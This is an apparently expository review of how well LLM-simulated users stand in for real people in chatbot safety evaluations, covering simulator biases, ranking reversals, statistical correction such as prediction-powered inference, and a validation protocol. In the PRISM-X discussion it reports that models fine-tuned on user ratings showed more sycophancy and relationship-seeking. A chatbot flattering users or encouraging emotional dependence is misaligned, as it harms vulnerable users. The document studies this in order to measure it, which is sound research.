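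The simulators in this study were fairly old open models. Newer models may do better, although they have made similar mistakes on other tests. In *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Behaviors?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) built 30 tests from 15 studies of how people think about and act on security and privacy. Twelve models averaged between 50 and 64 points out of 100. Larger models weren't reliably better, and GPT-4.1 came last, more than ten points behind the smaller GPT-4.1-Mini.

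Eleven of the tests examine how a change affects behaviour. For example, people reveal more sensitive information on a website that looks casual than on one that looks professional. Gemini 2.5 Flash reproduced the direction of this effect when it received only a demographic profile. When its persona also described attitudes relevant to the situation, the effect reversed, because the simulated people distrusted the casual site and trusted the professional one. That type of persona had the best average score on the behaviour tests, so a good average doesn't guarantee the right direction on a particular question.

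The scores on these tests are easy to misread. The researchers divide the rate of a behaviour under one condition by its rate under the other, giving a ratio r, and calculate

score = 50 × r, if r is 1 or less

score = 50 + 50 × ln(r) / ln(100), if r is between 1 and 100

A score below 50 means the effect was reversed. Above 50, the score rises with the size of the simulated effect, regardless of the size of the human effect. A score of 95 requires the behaviour to be about 63 times as common under one condition as under the other. The scores above 95 that Li and colleagues report for some behaviour tests could therefore come from simulated people who react far more strongly than real ones.

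Bang, Kim and Min (2026) measured this kind of overreaction in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*. In the original experiment, people read a news story about crime, terrorism, health care or economic stimulus and then rated government spending in five areas. Reading a story changed their opinions on its topic by an average of 0.10 standard deviations. The opinions of simulated people with standard demographic personas changed by 0.64 standard deviations when Qwen played them and 0.45 when Gemma did.

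Qwen's results still largely matched the human results on which stories affected which opinions, with a correlation of 0.85 between the two patterns of effects. The researchers then gave each simulated person lasting quirks, such as a low interest in politics or unusual views on one issue. This reduced the effects to between 0.39 and 0.48 for Qwen and 0.31 for Gemma, still at least three times the human effect.

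Simulated people can also appear to change their minds when nothing has happened to them. When people retook a political survey ten days later, 8.1% of their answers had moved to the other side of the scale's midpoint. For respondents simulated with Qwen, the figure was 14.9–18.1% across several common methods for making them more varied. An evaluation that counts how many simulated users change their beliefs after talking to a chatbot needs a control group, or some of this randomness will be counted as the chatbot's effect.

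No single correction would fix all these effects. Shrinking every simulated effect to a sixth of its size would roughly correct Qwen's reaction to news stories, but it would make Phi's reaction to uncertainty even less realistic. In conversations, one of the GPT-based simulators that Huang tested missed an effect altogether. Unlike real users, it disputed the chatbot's challenges no more often than its endorsements.

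### How a simulation can reverse a ranking

In a hypothetical example, an old version of a chatbot gives harmful replies in 6% of conversations with simulated users, and a new version does so in 4%. With people, the old version's rate is 6% and the new version's is 7%.

| | Simulated users | People | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| New version | 4% | 7% | −3 points |
| Old version | 6% | 6% | 0 points |
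| New minus old | −2 points | +1 point | −3 points |

The developer would release the new version believing it had cut harmful replies by a third, when it had made them more common. Simulated users tend to state everything clearly, so this could happen if the new version handles clearly stated risks better but is worse at noticing hints.

Each simulated rate is the true rate plus a bias, so subtracting one from the other gives

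simulated difference = true difference + (bias for new version − bias for old version)

Here, the simulated difference equals the true difference plus the difference in bias: −2 = 1 + (−3 − 0). Equal biases would have cancelled out. The ranking reverses only when the difference in bias has the opposite sign to the true difference and is larger in magnitude.

A simulator can rank chatbots correctly even when its bias differs between them. If it halves every rate of harmful replies, chatbots with true rates of 12% and 8% will score 6% and 4%. The biases are −6 and −4 points, but the order is right. An estimate from these scores of how many harmful replies the safer chatbot would prevent would still be half the true number.

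Running more conversations doesn't protect against a reversal. With a standard error of about one point, as in the earlier example of two versions facing the same personas, the false two-point improvement is already borderline statistically significant.

How large a difference the developer can trust depends on how far the biases can diverge. If all it knows is that each bias lies within three points of zero, the simulated difference could be off by as much as six points. The developer can do better if it has human data on several chatbots and knows how strongly their biases correlate. If biases have a standard deviation of s across chatbots and a correlation of c between two of them, the typical error in the difference is

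typical error = s × √(2 × (1 − c))

When s is three points, the typical error is 4.2 points if the biases are unrelated and 1.3 points if their correlation is 0.9. Two versions of the same chatbot probably have more similar biases than chatbots from different companies, but a developer that has just retrained its model to handle users differently can't assume this.

### Tests of whether rankings agree

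Seshadri and colleagues tested only one agent, as did Zhou and colleagues in their study of 31 simulators. Neither study can therefore show whether simulated and real customers would rank agents in the same order. Testing this requires people to talk to several agents.

*SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025) collected 909 conversations in which 107 people worked on mathematics problems or documents with nine AI assistants, along with the people's ratings. GPT-4o later played these people in conversations with the same assistants and rated the conversations. With basic instructions, the rank correlation between its ratings and the human ratings was 0.61 for mathematics and 0.55 for documents, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. When GPT-4o also received a profile of the person's habits and preferences, the correlations rose to 0.77 and 0.70.

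The study's data can also be used to separate the simulator's errors from the judge's. When GPT-4o rated the real people's conversations, its ratings correlated with their own at 0.83 for mathematics and 0.89 for documents. Replacing the person with a simulated user therefore lowered the correlation by 0.06 for mathematics and 0.19 for documents.

These results are encouraging, but Dou and colleagues calculated the correlations over 27 combinations of an assistant with a difficulty level or document type, not over the nine assistants alone. If people and simulators both gave lower ratings on harder problems, this would raise the correlation without showing that they agreed about the assistants. On documents, people rated seven of the nine assistants about equally, so much of the agreement may come from recognising the two weak ones. The profiles also came from the conversations the simulator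 was meant to reproduce, which a developer with no human data wouldn't have.

The researchers then ranked 18 assistants using only simulated users. In mathematics, the average rating out of 10 was 8.89 for GPT-5, 8.87 for GPT-4.1 and 8.84 for GPT-4o. The simulated ratings correlate far too weakly with human ratings to support a ranking based on such small differences.

*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) matched human and simulated experiments more closely. The researchers invited back 530 people from 52 countries who had rated language models two years earlier. Each person talked to four models, without knowing which was which, and ranked them. The researchers had fine-tuned one model on that person's own past ratings and another on everyone's. The third had a description of the person in its instructions, and the fourth was a standard Llama model.

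GPT-4o then repeated the experiment in the role of each participant. In one version, it held its own conversations, and its overall scores for the four models correlated at 0.98 with the human scores and put the models in the same order. In the other, it ranked the models after reading the participants' conversations. The correlation was 0.99, but the top two models swapped places. People hardly distinguished between those two either, so the swap isn't a serious error.

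A correlation of 0.98 is less impressive with only four models, since a random ordering would match the human one 1 time in 24. GPT-4o was much worse at predicting individual preferences. When it held its own conversations, it picked the person's favourite model 32.3% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Reading the person's real conversations raised this to 40.1%. The participants' own numerical ratings identified the model they had ranked first 68.8% of the time.

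Errors in individual simulated users can cancel out in an overall ranking of models if they point in different directions. The ranking is then more reliable than any one simulated user, but a developer shouldn't use the same simulation to decide which model is best for a specific group, such as people with depression.

Two simulators can agree with each other more closely than either agrees with people. *EIBench* (2026), a test of how well models handle people's emotions, ranked models using Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek-V4-Pro as simulated users. Each simulator scored its own model higher than the other simulator did. After the researchers removed these two models, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.93 with each other, but only 0.82 and 0.70 with a ranking by human testers. Without the human ranking, the 0.93 would make the simulated rankings look more trustworthy than they are.

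*AutoSim* compared a simulated user's ranking of 14 search systems with a ranking by NIST, the American standards agency. Kendall's tau between the two rankings was 0.65. Tau is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, so the simulated user ordered about 16 of the 91 pairs of systems differently from NIST.

The choice of judge can also make rankings appear to agree. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) proposes scoring each agent by how often users accept its work or end the session satisfied, minus how often they correct or reject it. Specifically, for each conversation,

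satisfaction = accepted replies + session endings − corrections − rejections

The method compares a ranking of agents from simulated users with a reference ranking, which in the paper's application comes from real users' reactions. The same Claude model labels the reactions in both. If it tends to mistake polite complaints for acceptance, the same agents may rank too high in both, making the simulator look better than it is.

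### How much of this evidence concerns safety

Most of these comparisons come from outside safety testing. Seshadri and colleagues studied shopping, Chen and colleagues studied surveys, and the rankings in *SimulatorArena* and *AutoSim* concern tutoring, writing and search. None of the ranking tests checked whether simulators and people put chatbots in the same order by how often they harmed or endangered users. OpenAI's pre-release forecasts of misbehaviour come closer, but they used messages written by real users.

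Simulators may look more accurate in customer service results than they would in a safety evaluation, because harmful replies are much rarer than failed tasks. An error of five percentage points is about a tenth of a 45% success rate, but it is larger than the 4% harm rate in the illustrative evaluation. Survey results are also an uncertain guide, because a safety evaluation measures a chatbot's replies and a survey involves no chatbot.

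The studies of reliance and security behaviour are more relevant to safety because they examine how people respond to a risk. Li and colleagues warn against assuming that simulated people are realistic in safety tests, since the simulated people often followed security rules more strictly than real people do. In one case, real people revealed more sensitive information when they had explicit control over its publication, but some simulated groups revealed less. A simulated user this careful might refuse to give a manipulative chatbot any personal details, and the evaluator would never see what the chatbot would have done with them.

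*PRISM-X* also measured two behaviours that worry safety researchers, sycophancy and seeking a relationship with the user. The two fine-tuned models showed more of both than the other models did. People preferred both traits, even after Kirk and colleagues controlled for reply length. The simulated users rewarded sycophancy about as much as people did, but when they held their own conversations they didn't share the preference for relationship-seeking. A developer relying on them would have missed one reason why training on user ratings could make a chatbot encourage emotional dependence.

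A simulator can also rank models exactly as people do and still be a poor guide to safety. People in this experiment preferred the models with more of the worrying traits, so a simulator that matched their preferences perfectly would have ranked those models first.

Few human results are available yet to compare with simulated results for users in serious distress. *SimAI* (2026) tested GPT-4o, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 with 42 simulated users in long conversations about problems such as delusions and emotional dependence. *SimAI* says its results depend on how clinically realistic those users are, and suggests checking the findings against conversations in which experts play the vulnerable person and, where ethical, against real conversations.

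## Checking and correcting simulated results with human data

A developer can compare simulated users with people in three ways. Experts can judge whether the simulated conversations look realistic, researchers can compare how often simulated users and people show the same behaviors, and the developer can run the evaluation with both groups and compare the results. Only the last comparison shows directly whether the illustrative 4% is close to the rate among people. It is also the most expensive, so developers have a reason to hope the other two can replace it.

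### Realism, behaviour and results

Simulated patients can earn good ratings from experts. In the evaluation of *SimAI*, 30 mental health professionals and trainees each wrote a profile of a patient with a condition they knew how to treat, then spent 15 minutes interviewing each of four simulators playing that patient. They gave SimAI an average of 4.60 out of 5 for authenticity, the highest of the four. One participant praised a severely depressed simulated patient who gave answers such as "Numb" and "Not sure". SimAI scored 3.87 for staying in role, below the 4.47 of the best other simulator, perhaps because SimAI varies a patient's behaviour more.

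The researchers say these ratings don't show that the simulated psychology matches what drives real patients. The raters also interviewed the simulated patients as a therapist would, whereas in the safety tests the simulated patients talk to a chatbot.

A clinician who reads one conversation can judge whether a patient might talk like that, but not how many patients do. In the earlier wine example, 90% of simulated nurses and 30% of real ones mentioned the wine in their first message. Even if clinicians rated every simulated message as realistic, the harm rate would still be wrong because too many of the simulated nurses mentioned the wine.

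Checking proportions requires a sample of human behaviour. *Human-Likeness is Multi-Dimensional* (Hosseinpourkhoshkbari, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared ten models with actors who had played patients in 21 medical interviews about breathing problems. Each model received the doctor's original questions one at a time, so the researchers could compare its answers with the actors' at 1,095 points.

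No model matched the actors on every measure. The actors averaged 12.9 words per answer and GPT-4o came close with 11.8, but its share of emotionally neutral answers differed from theirs by 22 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was among the closest in meaning but gave longer answers. All ten models used fewer interjections and fillers than the actors, and on average they expressed more fear, sadness and disgust. The researchers didn't check their measures against clinicians' judgements, so a model that scores well on them might still seem unrealistic to a doctor.

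Researchers can also train a classifier to tell real conversations from simulated ones. *Evaluating Customer Simulators* (2026) describes this as better suited to free-flowing conversations than comparing their wording. If the classifier does no better than guessing, it has found no difference between the two sets, but rare behaviour hardly affects its score. Suppose one real user in 100 insists on a double dose, no simulated user does, and the two groups are otherwise identical. The best possible classifier would be right only 50.5% of the time. If the chatbot gives in to half the people who insist, the simulation misses harmful replies in 0.5% of conversations, an eighth of the reported 4%.

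Simulated users can also talk like people but make different decisions. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) compares simulated customers with the customers in 2,790 real sales conversations with verified purchase records. After a sales pitch, simulated customers deliberated 75% of the time and real customers 45%. The paper calls matching how users talk "necessary but not sufficient" for testing an agent that tries to change a decision. "Necessary" may be slightly too strong for estimating a harm rate, because a simulated user who writes far too much could still provoke the same failures as a real one, or its errors could cancel out. Checking this requires comparing the simulated results with human results.

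### The case against informal validation

Researchers often compare a model with people on a few tasks, find a reasonable match and then use the model alone on related tasks. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) calls this heuristic validation and argues that even a close match on the original tasks can't rule out systematic bias on the new ones.

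A high replication rate can overstate how well simulated results match human ones, because a model that almost always finds an effect will reproduce most of the real ones. Hullman and colleagues cite a replication of 156 experiments in psychology and management in which language models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects. Depending on the model, they also produced significant effects in up to 83% of the cases where people had shown none.

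Hullman and colleagues then ask when a researcher could safely use model answers in place of human ones, and take two conditions from work by Ludwig and colleagues. One is that the model didn't see the scenarios in training. If it memorised published results, its accuracy on those studies is weak evidence of its accuracy on new ones. Companies rarely publish what their largest models were trained on, so outsiders usually can't check this.

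Researchers can write a complete list of scenarios, draw some at random and test only those with people. The match between simulated and human results on the random sample then estimates the match on the whole list, even if the model has memorised part of the list. The estimate doesn't apply to scenarios outside the list.

The other condition is harder to meet. Replacing people with the model must not change the averages the researcher uses to calculate the result. Small errors can violate this condition if they are related to a variable in the analysis. Hullman and colleagues describe a demonstration in which a model's labels were correct 90% of the time. A regression using those labels was still off by about 30%, and its 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time. To confirm that a simulator meets this condition on a new task, the researcher would need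 the human answers it was supposed to replace.

This argument is about what informal validation can guarantee, not how often it goes wrong. A simulator that has matched people in ten varied safety evaluations is more likely to match them in an eleventh than an unchecked simulator is, but the developer can't calculate a margin of error from that record.

### Exploratory use

Hullman and colleagues see less risk in using simulation to decide what to test on people. For example, a chatbot developer could try 100 warnings on simulated users, then run a human trial of the most promising ones.

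This saves effort only if the simulation separates good ideas from bad ones well enough. Suppose ten of the 100 warnings work. At the rates in the replication study, the simulation would pick about eight of those ten (81%) and about 75 of the other 90 (83%). Roughly one in ten of the selected warnings would be effective, the same as before the screening. Those rates are the highest in the study, and a better simulator might do much better. Small effects are the hardest to screen. In another study Hullman and colleagues describe, simulations correctly predicted the direction of 10 out of 12 effects, and both mistakes involved smaller effects.

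Simulated users are more useful for finding failures than for ruling them out, because a person can check each failure they find. A false lead wastes only the few minutes a reviewer such as a pharmacist needs to read the transcript. But a developer shouldn't drop a scenario from human testing because simulated users had no trouble with it.

Hullman and colleagues suggest that when research groups report their final human results, they also report how they used simulations during exploration. Over time, these reports would show how far simulated rankings can be trusted in each field.

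### Prediction-powered inference

For claims that need a margin of error, Hullman and colleagues recommend statistical calibration, which uses human data to estimate the simulator's error and correct for it. The best-known method is prediction-powered inference. It takes the simulated rate from a large set of scenarios and adds the average gap between people and simulated users on a smaller set that both have completed:

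corrected rate = simulated rate on the large set + (human rate − simulated rate on the paired set)

Suppose the evaluator in the illustrative example draws 1,200 different scenarios at random from a long list. Simulated users go through all of them, and people go through 200. On the 1,000 scenarios without people, simulated users get a harmful reply in 4.0% of conversations. On the other 200, people get a harmful reply in 14 conversations (7.0%) and simulated users in nine (4.5%). Adding this difference of 2.5 percentage points to the 4.0% gives a corrected rate of 6.5%.

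Because the evaluator chose both sets at random from the same list, the simulated rates would be equal on average over many repetitions. They cancel out, leaving the human rate. The correction therefore removes the simulator's bias however large it is, but it can make the estimate less precise:

variance = variance of simulated outcomes / 1,000 + variance of (human − simulated) outcomes / 200

Suppose four of the 200 scenarios led to a harmful reply with both the person and the simulated user. The correlation between the two outcomes is then about 0.3, and the corrected rate has a standard error of about 2.05 percentage points. The 200 human conversations alone would have given a harmful-reply rate of 7.0% with a standard error of 1.80 points, so the evaluator would have had a more precise estimate without the simulation.

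A later version of the method, PPI++, avoids this by giving the simulated results a weight, λ:

corrected rate = human rate − λ × (simulated rate on the paired set − simulated rate on the large set)

A weight of 1 gives the original 6.5%, and a weight of 0 gives the 7.0% from the human data alone. The evaluator uses the paired data to choose the weight that minimises the variance. Here that weight is about 0.31, which gives a rate of 6.8% with a standard error of about 1.74 points. This is as precise as an estimate from about 216 human conversations alone, rather than the 200 collected. The simulation was worth running if simulating 1,200 conversations costs less than recruiting 16 more people.

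Running more simulated conversations wouldn't help much. Even with an unlimited number, the best weight reduces the variance by the square of the correlation between simulated and human results. At a correlation of 0.3, that is a 9% reduction, so 200 people would give the precision of 220 people without simulation. At 0.5 they would give the precision of 267, and at 0.7 of 392. The gain depends on whether simulated users run into trouble in the same scenarios as people do. A simulator with exactly the right overall failure rate adds nothing if its failures occur in unrelated scenarios.

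The evaluator can raise the correlation between simulated and human outcomes by running each scenario several times with simulated users and averaging the results, which estimates each scenario's risk more precisely. Suppose two people's outcomes in the same scenario correlate at 0.3, and the simulated user behaves just like another person. One simulated run per scenario correlates with the human outcome at 0.3, the average of five runs at 0.45, and the average of very many at 0.55.

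### How well correction works in practice

*Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (Krsteski, Russo and colleagues, 2026) compares correcting simulated answers with improving the prompts and with fine-tuning (training a model further on human answers). The researchers used three American survey questions about what people had eaten the day before, their standard of living compared with their parents', and the Supreme Court's impartiality. Four fairly small models answered in four ways, and the researchers corrected each set of answers using answers from 100 real respondents.

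The table gives the average error over the three questions, as a percentage of the true value. The last column gives the gain in effective sample size compared with using the 100 people alone.

| How the model produced answers | Error, uncorrected | Error, corrected with a weight of 1 | Error, corrected with the best weight | Gain with the best weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt with demographics | 55.6% | 11.2% | 4.3% | 3–6% |
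| Prompt with a persona based on the person's earlier answers | 50.8% | 9.3% | 5.4% | 1–14% |
| Fine-tuning on earlier answers to the same survey | 34.7% | 7.3% | 2.8% | 1–3% |
| Fine-tuning on many other opinion questions | 86.2% | 19.1% | 3.5% | 1–2% |

Without correction, all four prompting and fine-tuning methods had a larger average error than a crude baseline that reused the previous day's meals and answered the opinion questions at random. The baseline's average error was 24.1%. Correction with a weight of 1 greatly reduced the methods' error but made their estimates less precise than estimates from the human answers alone.

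The errors in the fourth column are low mainly because of the 100 people's answers, which were unbiased to begin with. The best weights averaged 0.15, 0.3 and 0.05 on the three questions, so the corrected estimates depended mostly on those answers. The models contributed only the gain in the last column, which is at most 14%. Hullman and colleagues report a similar figure from a study of moral dilemmas, in which 10,000 human decisions combined with 100,000 simulated ones were worth at most 11,275 human decisions.

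Ye, Zhao and Wang (2025) had much better results with wine reviews in *Fine-Tune, Then Rectify*. Their method fine-tunes a model on some of the human ratings and uses the rest for correction. It needed 48–54% fewer human ratings than a simple average to reach the same accuracy. The text of a wine review probably predicts its rating much better than someone's age and income predict their lunch.

Ye and colleagues also fine-tuned the model to make its errors consistent, rather than small as developers usually do, because correction can fully remove a constant error, such as always being five points too high. This reduced the variance of the final estimate by 22–42%. With very few human ratings, prompting followed by correction worked better than fine-tuning.

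Human answers used for fine-tuning can't also be used for the standard correction, because the model will look more accurate on answers it has already seen. When Krsteski and colleagues divided 1,000 human answers between the two uses, the error was lowest when 20% went to fine-tuning and 80% to correction.

Correcting the overall average can make the results worse for some groups. After Krsteski and colleagues shifted a fine-tuned model's diet answers to match the corrected average, the error fell in six of the seven groups they examined but rose from 4.6% to 7.3% for women. A safety evaluator who wants to make claims about older users or people with depression needs enough human conversations from those groups.

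### Applying the correction to conversations

A survey researcher can pair a person's answer with a simulated answer to the same question. Conversations are harder to pair because each message depends on the ones before it. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) starts its simulated conversations with a real user's first message, but they then diverge from the originals and may end after a different number of turns, so the fifth message in one has no counterpart in the other.

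Hosseinpourkhoshkbari and colleagues avoided this by holding the doctor's side of the interview constant. That works for comparing how patients talk, but not for measuring how often a chatbot gives harmful replies, because the constant side can't react to what the patient says.

For a harm rate, the evaluator should pair whole human and simulated conversations by scenario. Kirk and colleagues did something similar in *PRISM-X* by giving the person and the simulated user the same instruction, such as to talk about their emotional well-being. The evaluator should then record one outcome per conversation, such as whether it contained a harmful reply, and compare the outcomes within each scenario.

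The standard correction also assumes that the paired scenarios and people resemble the rest of the target population. Suppose simulated users underestimate the harm rate by 2.5 percentage points in ordinary scenarios and by 10 points in crises, which make up a tenth of the total. If the paired set contains no crisis scenarios, the correction will raise the simulated rate from 4.0% to 6.5%. The correct rate is 4.0 + 0.9 × 2.5 + 0.1 × 10, or about 7.3%.

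*Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* (Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2025) addresses unrepresentative samples of people who rate chatbot replies. Online raters tend to be younger and better educated than the public, and many decline to rate disturbing material. The method predicts human ratings from the rater's characteristics, the content and a simulated rating, then averages those predictions over the target population. It then adds the average prediction error among the people who did respond, giving more weight to underrepresented kinds of people and content. The result is valid if either the predictions or the weights are good enough. In tests on partly or wholly artificial data, the method tolerated greater sample distortion than standard methods.

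Guerdan and colleagues still have to assume that people with the same recorded characteristics would give the same ratings in the study as in the target population. The equivalent assumption about conversations is doubtful, because a volunteer who chats about sleeping pills in the afternoon may match a night-shift nurse in age, job and education but behave quite differently from her at four in the morning.

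Some corrections carry over from one population to another. In *Wrong Together*, Zerhoudi (2026) had six models answer 60 opinion questions as people from 12 countries. He estimated the models' average error for each answer in seven countries and subtracted it from their estimates for the other five. The average error in those five fell from 19.4 to 12.9 percentage points. Corrections from unrelated questions raised it to 24.6 points.

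The correction helped more when the models made similar errors across countries. It reduced the error by 12.3 points in the third of questions where the errors were most similar, but by only 1.9 points in the third where they varied most. The average error after correction was still 12.9 points, above the ten points that Zerhoudi treats as acceptable. A developer could try to reuse a correction for a similar group of users, but would need some human data from that group to know whether it worked.

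Reusing a correction after changing the chatbot is riskier. In the earlier example of a reversed ranking, simulated and human rates matched for the old version, so a correction fitted to that version would be zero. Using it for the new version would leave the simulated rate at 4%, although people got harmful replies in 7% of conversations.

The correction also depends on the judge. If the same model labels all the conversations, the corrected rate estimates the rate that model's labels would give for human conversations, including its labeling errors. If experts label the human conversations and the model labels the simulated ones, the correction accounts for the average errors of both the simulator and the judge. In either case, the evaluator has to refit the correction after changing the judge.

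### Splitting the error into its sources

A corrected rate doesn't show whether the original error came from the scenarios, the simulated user or the judge. Survey researchers have a similar problem, and some solve it by linking survey answers to administrative records. *An empirical total survey error decomposition using data combination* (Meyer and Mittag, 2021) combines data sources to estimate total survey error and splits it into coverage error, error from unanswered questions and measurement error.

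Suppose a survey asks people how much they received in benefits, and the researchers can link each respondent to the agency's payment records. For people who answered, the difference between the answer and the record is measurement error. For people who skipped the question, the records show what their answers should have been. The researchers can also compare payments to everyone in the survey with payments to the whole population to see how far the survey's coverage distorts the total.

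No agency keeps records of harmful chatbot replies, but an evaluator can imitate the method by replacing one part of the simulation at a time. The figures in this table are invented.

| Scenarios | User | Judge | Harm rate | Change from the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator's own list | Simulated | Model | 4% | – |
| Random draw from logs | Simulated | Model | 5% | +1 point: coverage |
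| Random draw from logs | People | Model | 8% | +3 points: measurement |
| Random draw from logs | People | Experts | 7% | −1 point: judging |

The original estimate of 4% is three percentage points too low. The list of scenarios lowers it by one point and the simulated users lower it by three, while the judge's mistakes raise it by one. If the judge makes the same mistakes with simulated users, replacing only the judge would lower the estimate to 3%, further from the truth. The evaluator should also record how many conversations each row lost, because people and simulated users may drop out for different reasons.

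Replacing the parts in a different order can change the size of each contribution in the split, for example if the judge makes more mistakes with real people. The differences are also uncertain. With 200 people and a correlation of 0.3, the three-point estimate of measurement error has a standard error of about two points, so the true value could easily be one point or five.

Payment records also don't depend on anyone's reading of a conversation, as expert labels do. The purchase records in *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* are a rare equivalent. With participants' consent, a health study could link conversations to later urgent care visits, which would also bring it closer to measuring harm to people instead of harmful replies.

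### A validation study, step by step

A developer that wants to check the rate in the illustrative evaluation could proceed as follows.

1. Write down the estimand and the largest acceptable error, such as two percentage points. Zerhoudi fixes this margin before the comparison and without regard to the width of the confidence interval, since otherwise a less precise study would be easier to pass.

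2. List the scenarios and have clinicians sort them into lower and higher risk. Draw lower-risk scenarios at random for the human part of the study. Earlier paired data can help decide which kinds need the most human conversations, as *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (2026) does for survey questions. If some kinds are more likely to be drawn, weight the results to compensate.

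3. Freeze the tested model, the simulator's instructions, the judge and the rules for lost conversations. Use separate scenarios for any further tuning of the simulator.

4. Recruit consenting adults who have had similar problems but aren't in crisis. Give them the situation and let them write in their own words. Have software screen each reply before they see it. If a reply looks harmful, save it, withhold it, end the conversation and have a clinician explain what happened. One confirmed harmful reply already decides the outcome, so ending early loses nothing that the harm rate needs. A pharmacist should read the other transcripts promptly in case the software missed something.

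5. Run simulated users through the same scenarios several times each, and through the rest of the lower-risk list.

6. Have experts label all the human conversations and a random sample of the simulated ones, mixed together and without being told which is which.

7. Calculate the corrected rate with a tuned weight, and compare the gap between people and simulated users with the margin from the first step.

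8. Repeat at least a small version of the study when the chatbot, the simulator, the judge or the user population changes.

Zerhoudi compares the confidence interval for the simulated estimate's error with the margin. The data support the estimate if the whole interval lies within the margin, contradict it if the whole interval lies outside, and otherwise leave the question unresolved. In the worked example, the gap on the 200 paired scenarios was 2.5 points, with a 95% interval from about −1.3 to 6.3, so a margin of two points leaves the question unresolved. Even if the observed gap were zero, the developer would need about 730 pairs to show that the simulator's error was within the margin, assuming the outcomes varied as much as they do here.

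Of the 14,388 differences between countries that Zerhoudi tested, the data supported 20%, contradicted 32% and left 48% unresolved. He also tested whether disagreement among the six models could show where human data was most needed. Setting aside the fifth of comparisons with the most disagreement reduced the share of wrong estimates among the resolved cases from 63.7% to 54.8%. Disagreement is therefore a reasonable guide to what to check first, but the models were often wrong together, and errors shared by all six made up 58% of the variance in their errors.

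The study can't expose people at risk of suicide or psychosis to a chatbot that might harm them, so the developer needs other evidence for the higher-risk scenarios. It could draw past conversations at random from its logs, remove identifying details, and have clinicians label the replies that real users received. If the old model is still available, simulated users could go through the same situations with it, which would give a paired comparison with the real conversations without exposing anyone to new harm. That comparison would apply to the old model, but replaying the logged messages to the new one would show how its next replies differ. Removing names may not protect someone whose story is unusual, so the developer should restrict access to the transcripts.

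Incident reports can reveal gaps in the scenarios. If 12 of 40 reports describe a kind of request that no scenario contains, the developer can add scenarios that do. The developer can also give a simulated user the circumstances described in a report and see whether the failure happens again. But the developer can't calculate a harm rate from reports, because they leave out the conversations that went well.

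Clinicians can also play patients like those they have treated, as *SimAI* suggests. They would probably include hints and evasions that a language model leaves out, but they would still be acting.

None of these sources justifies applying the 2.5-point correction from lower-risk volunteers to people in crisis. The developer should publish a corrected rate for the lower-risk scenarios and report the higher-risk results separately, as rates among simulated users.
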